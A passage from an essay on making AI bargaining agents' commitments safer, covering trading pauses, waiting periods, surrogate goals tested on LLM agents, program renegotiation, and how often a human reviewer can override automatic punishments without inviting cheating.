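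Pauses need to apply to everyone. On the day of the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the shares of Accenture, a consulting company. Duffy believed that orders then moved to other exchanges without comparable safeguards. Less than two minutes later, the price had fallen to one cent. Many trading firms had pauses of their own, and when they all withdrew at once, almost nobody was left to buy. Regulators later tightened the rules, but according to Encyclopedia.pub the new rules proved inadequate in another flash crash in August 2015. States have no common authority that can halt them, so they would have to agree on a pause beforehand and trust each other to observe it.

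A waiting period could also come before a commitment takes effect. The two agents on the river could publish their demands, see that these added up to 117 units, and revise them before either was bound. Each might still hold out, hoping the other would revise first, but neither could commit without knowing the other's demand.

A reversible first step limits the damage from a false trigger. An agent can freeze a payment before it cancels a contract, much as Strategic Air Command could start its bombers' engines and then shut them down. But the other side's agent may treat the first step as hostile. The two sides would need to agree which steps are precautions, and those steps should not trigger either agent's response.

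### Making a mistaken punishment cheaper

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes no party worse off. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tested one kind, called a surrogate goal. In the paper's example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses to give in and the rival carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

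Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with an ordinary threat and an equivalent "surrogate" threat to burn money, and measured whether models gave in to both equally often. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal, which meant treating the surrogate threat like the ordinary one, worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better, as did a method with three separate steps, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary one and then responded to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old, and newer ones may follow the simple instruction better.

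Surrogate goals could make false triggers nearly harmless, though no rarer. If an agent's fixed punishment were to burn its own money, and the other side's agent treated that as a serious loss, a misreading would cost only the money. However, the threat works only if the threatened agent would give way to it. A government that can overrule its agent would be very unlikely to give up territory because an enemy had burned its own money. Surrogate goals are therefore much better suited to commercial disputes, where firms may leave the decision to their agents, than to nuclear ones.

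In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) use programs that renegotiate, so that agents whose demands clash, like those on the river, could move to a division that both prefer to fighting. This requires each program to respond to the other's inner workings. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that such schemes have problems when an agent cannot fully inspect the other's code or when the code can change after inspection. Armed forces would be especially unwilling to let others inspect their code.

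### Whether any override invites exploitation

Defenders of strict commitments can object that an opponent will cheat if it knows that a reviewer sometimes stops the punishment. How much this matters depends on how often the reviewer excuses real violations. With the usual payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 2 points and then loses 3 when the punishment comes. If the reviewer wrongly excuses a share *m* of real defections, cheating pays only if

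2 > 3 × (1 − *m*)

which means that *m* must be more than a third. A reviewer could wrongly excuse three real violations in ten and still leave a patient opponent with no reason to cheat. Against a harsher punishment than tit-for-tat's, the reviewer could excuse even more.

But a clever opponent would choose violations that look like errors rather than cheat at random, and the reviewer might excuse most of them. The reviewer can counter this by looking for patterns. If the fishing agents misread 1% of lawful catches, three or more apparent violations in ten weeks would happen by chance only about once in 9,000 such periods, so the reviewer can excuse a single doubtful reading and still punish the third. An opponent could then get away with an occasional small violation, but that is a small loss to accept for keeping an agreement that would otherwise collapse within a year.

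Commitments without an override can also be exploited. An opponent who knows the exact trigger can stay just below it, and an outsider can set it off on purpose. In 2015, US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with fraud and market manipulation. They accused him of, among other things, using spoofing algorithms, which create a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders the trader means to cancel. Similarly, a country that wanted two of its rivals to fight could forge the evidence that their agents were bound to act on.

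The objection is strongest when a single violation could decide the outcome, for example if a first strike would destroy the missiles needed to retaliate. Waiting for a third reading is then impossible, and even a short review might come too late. As with launch on warning, the better remedy is forces that can survive the strike, which would give the reviewer time.
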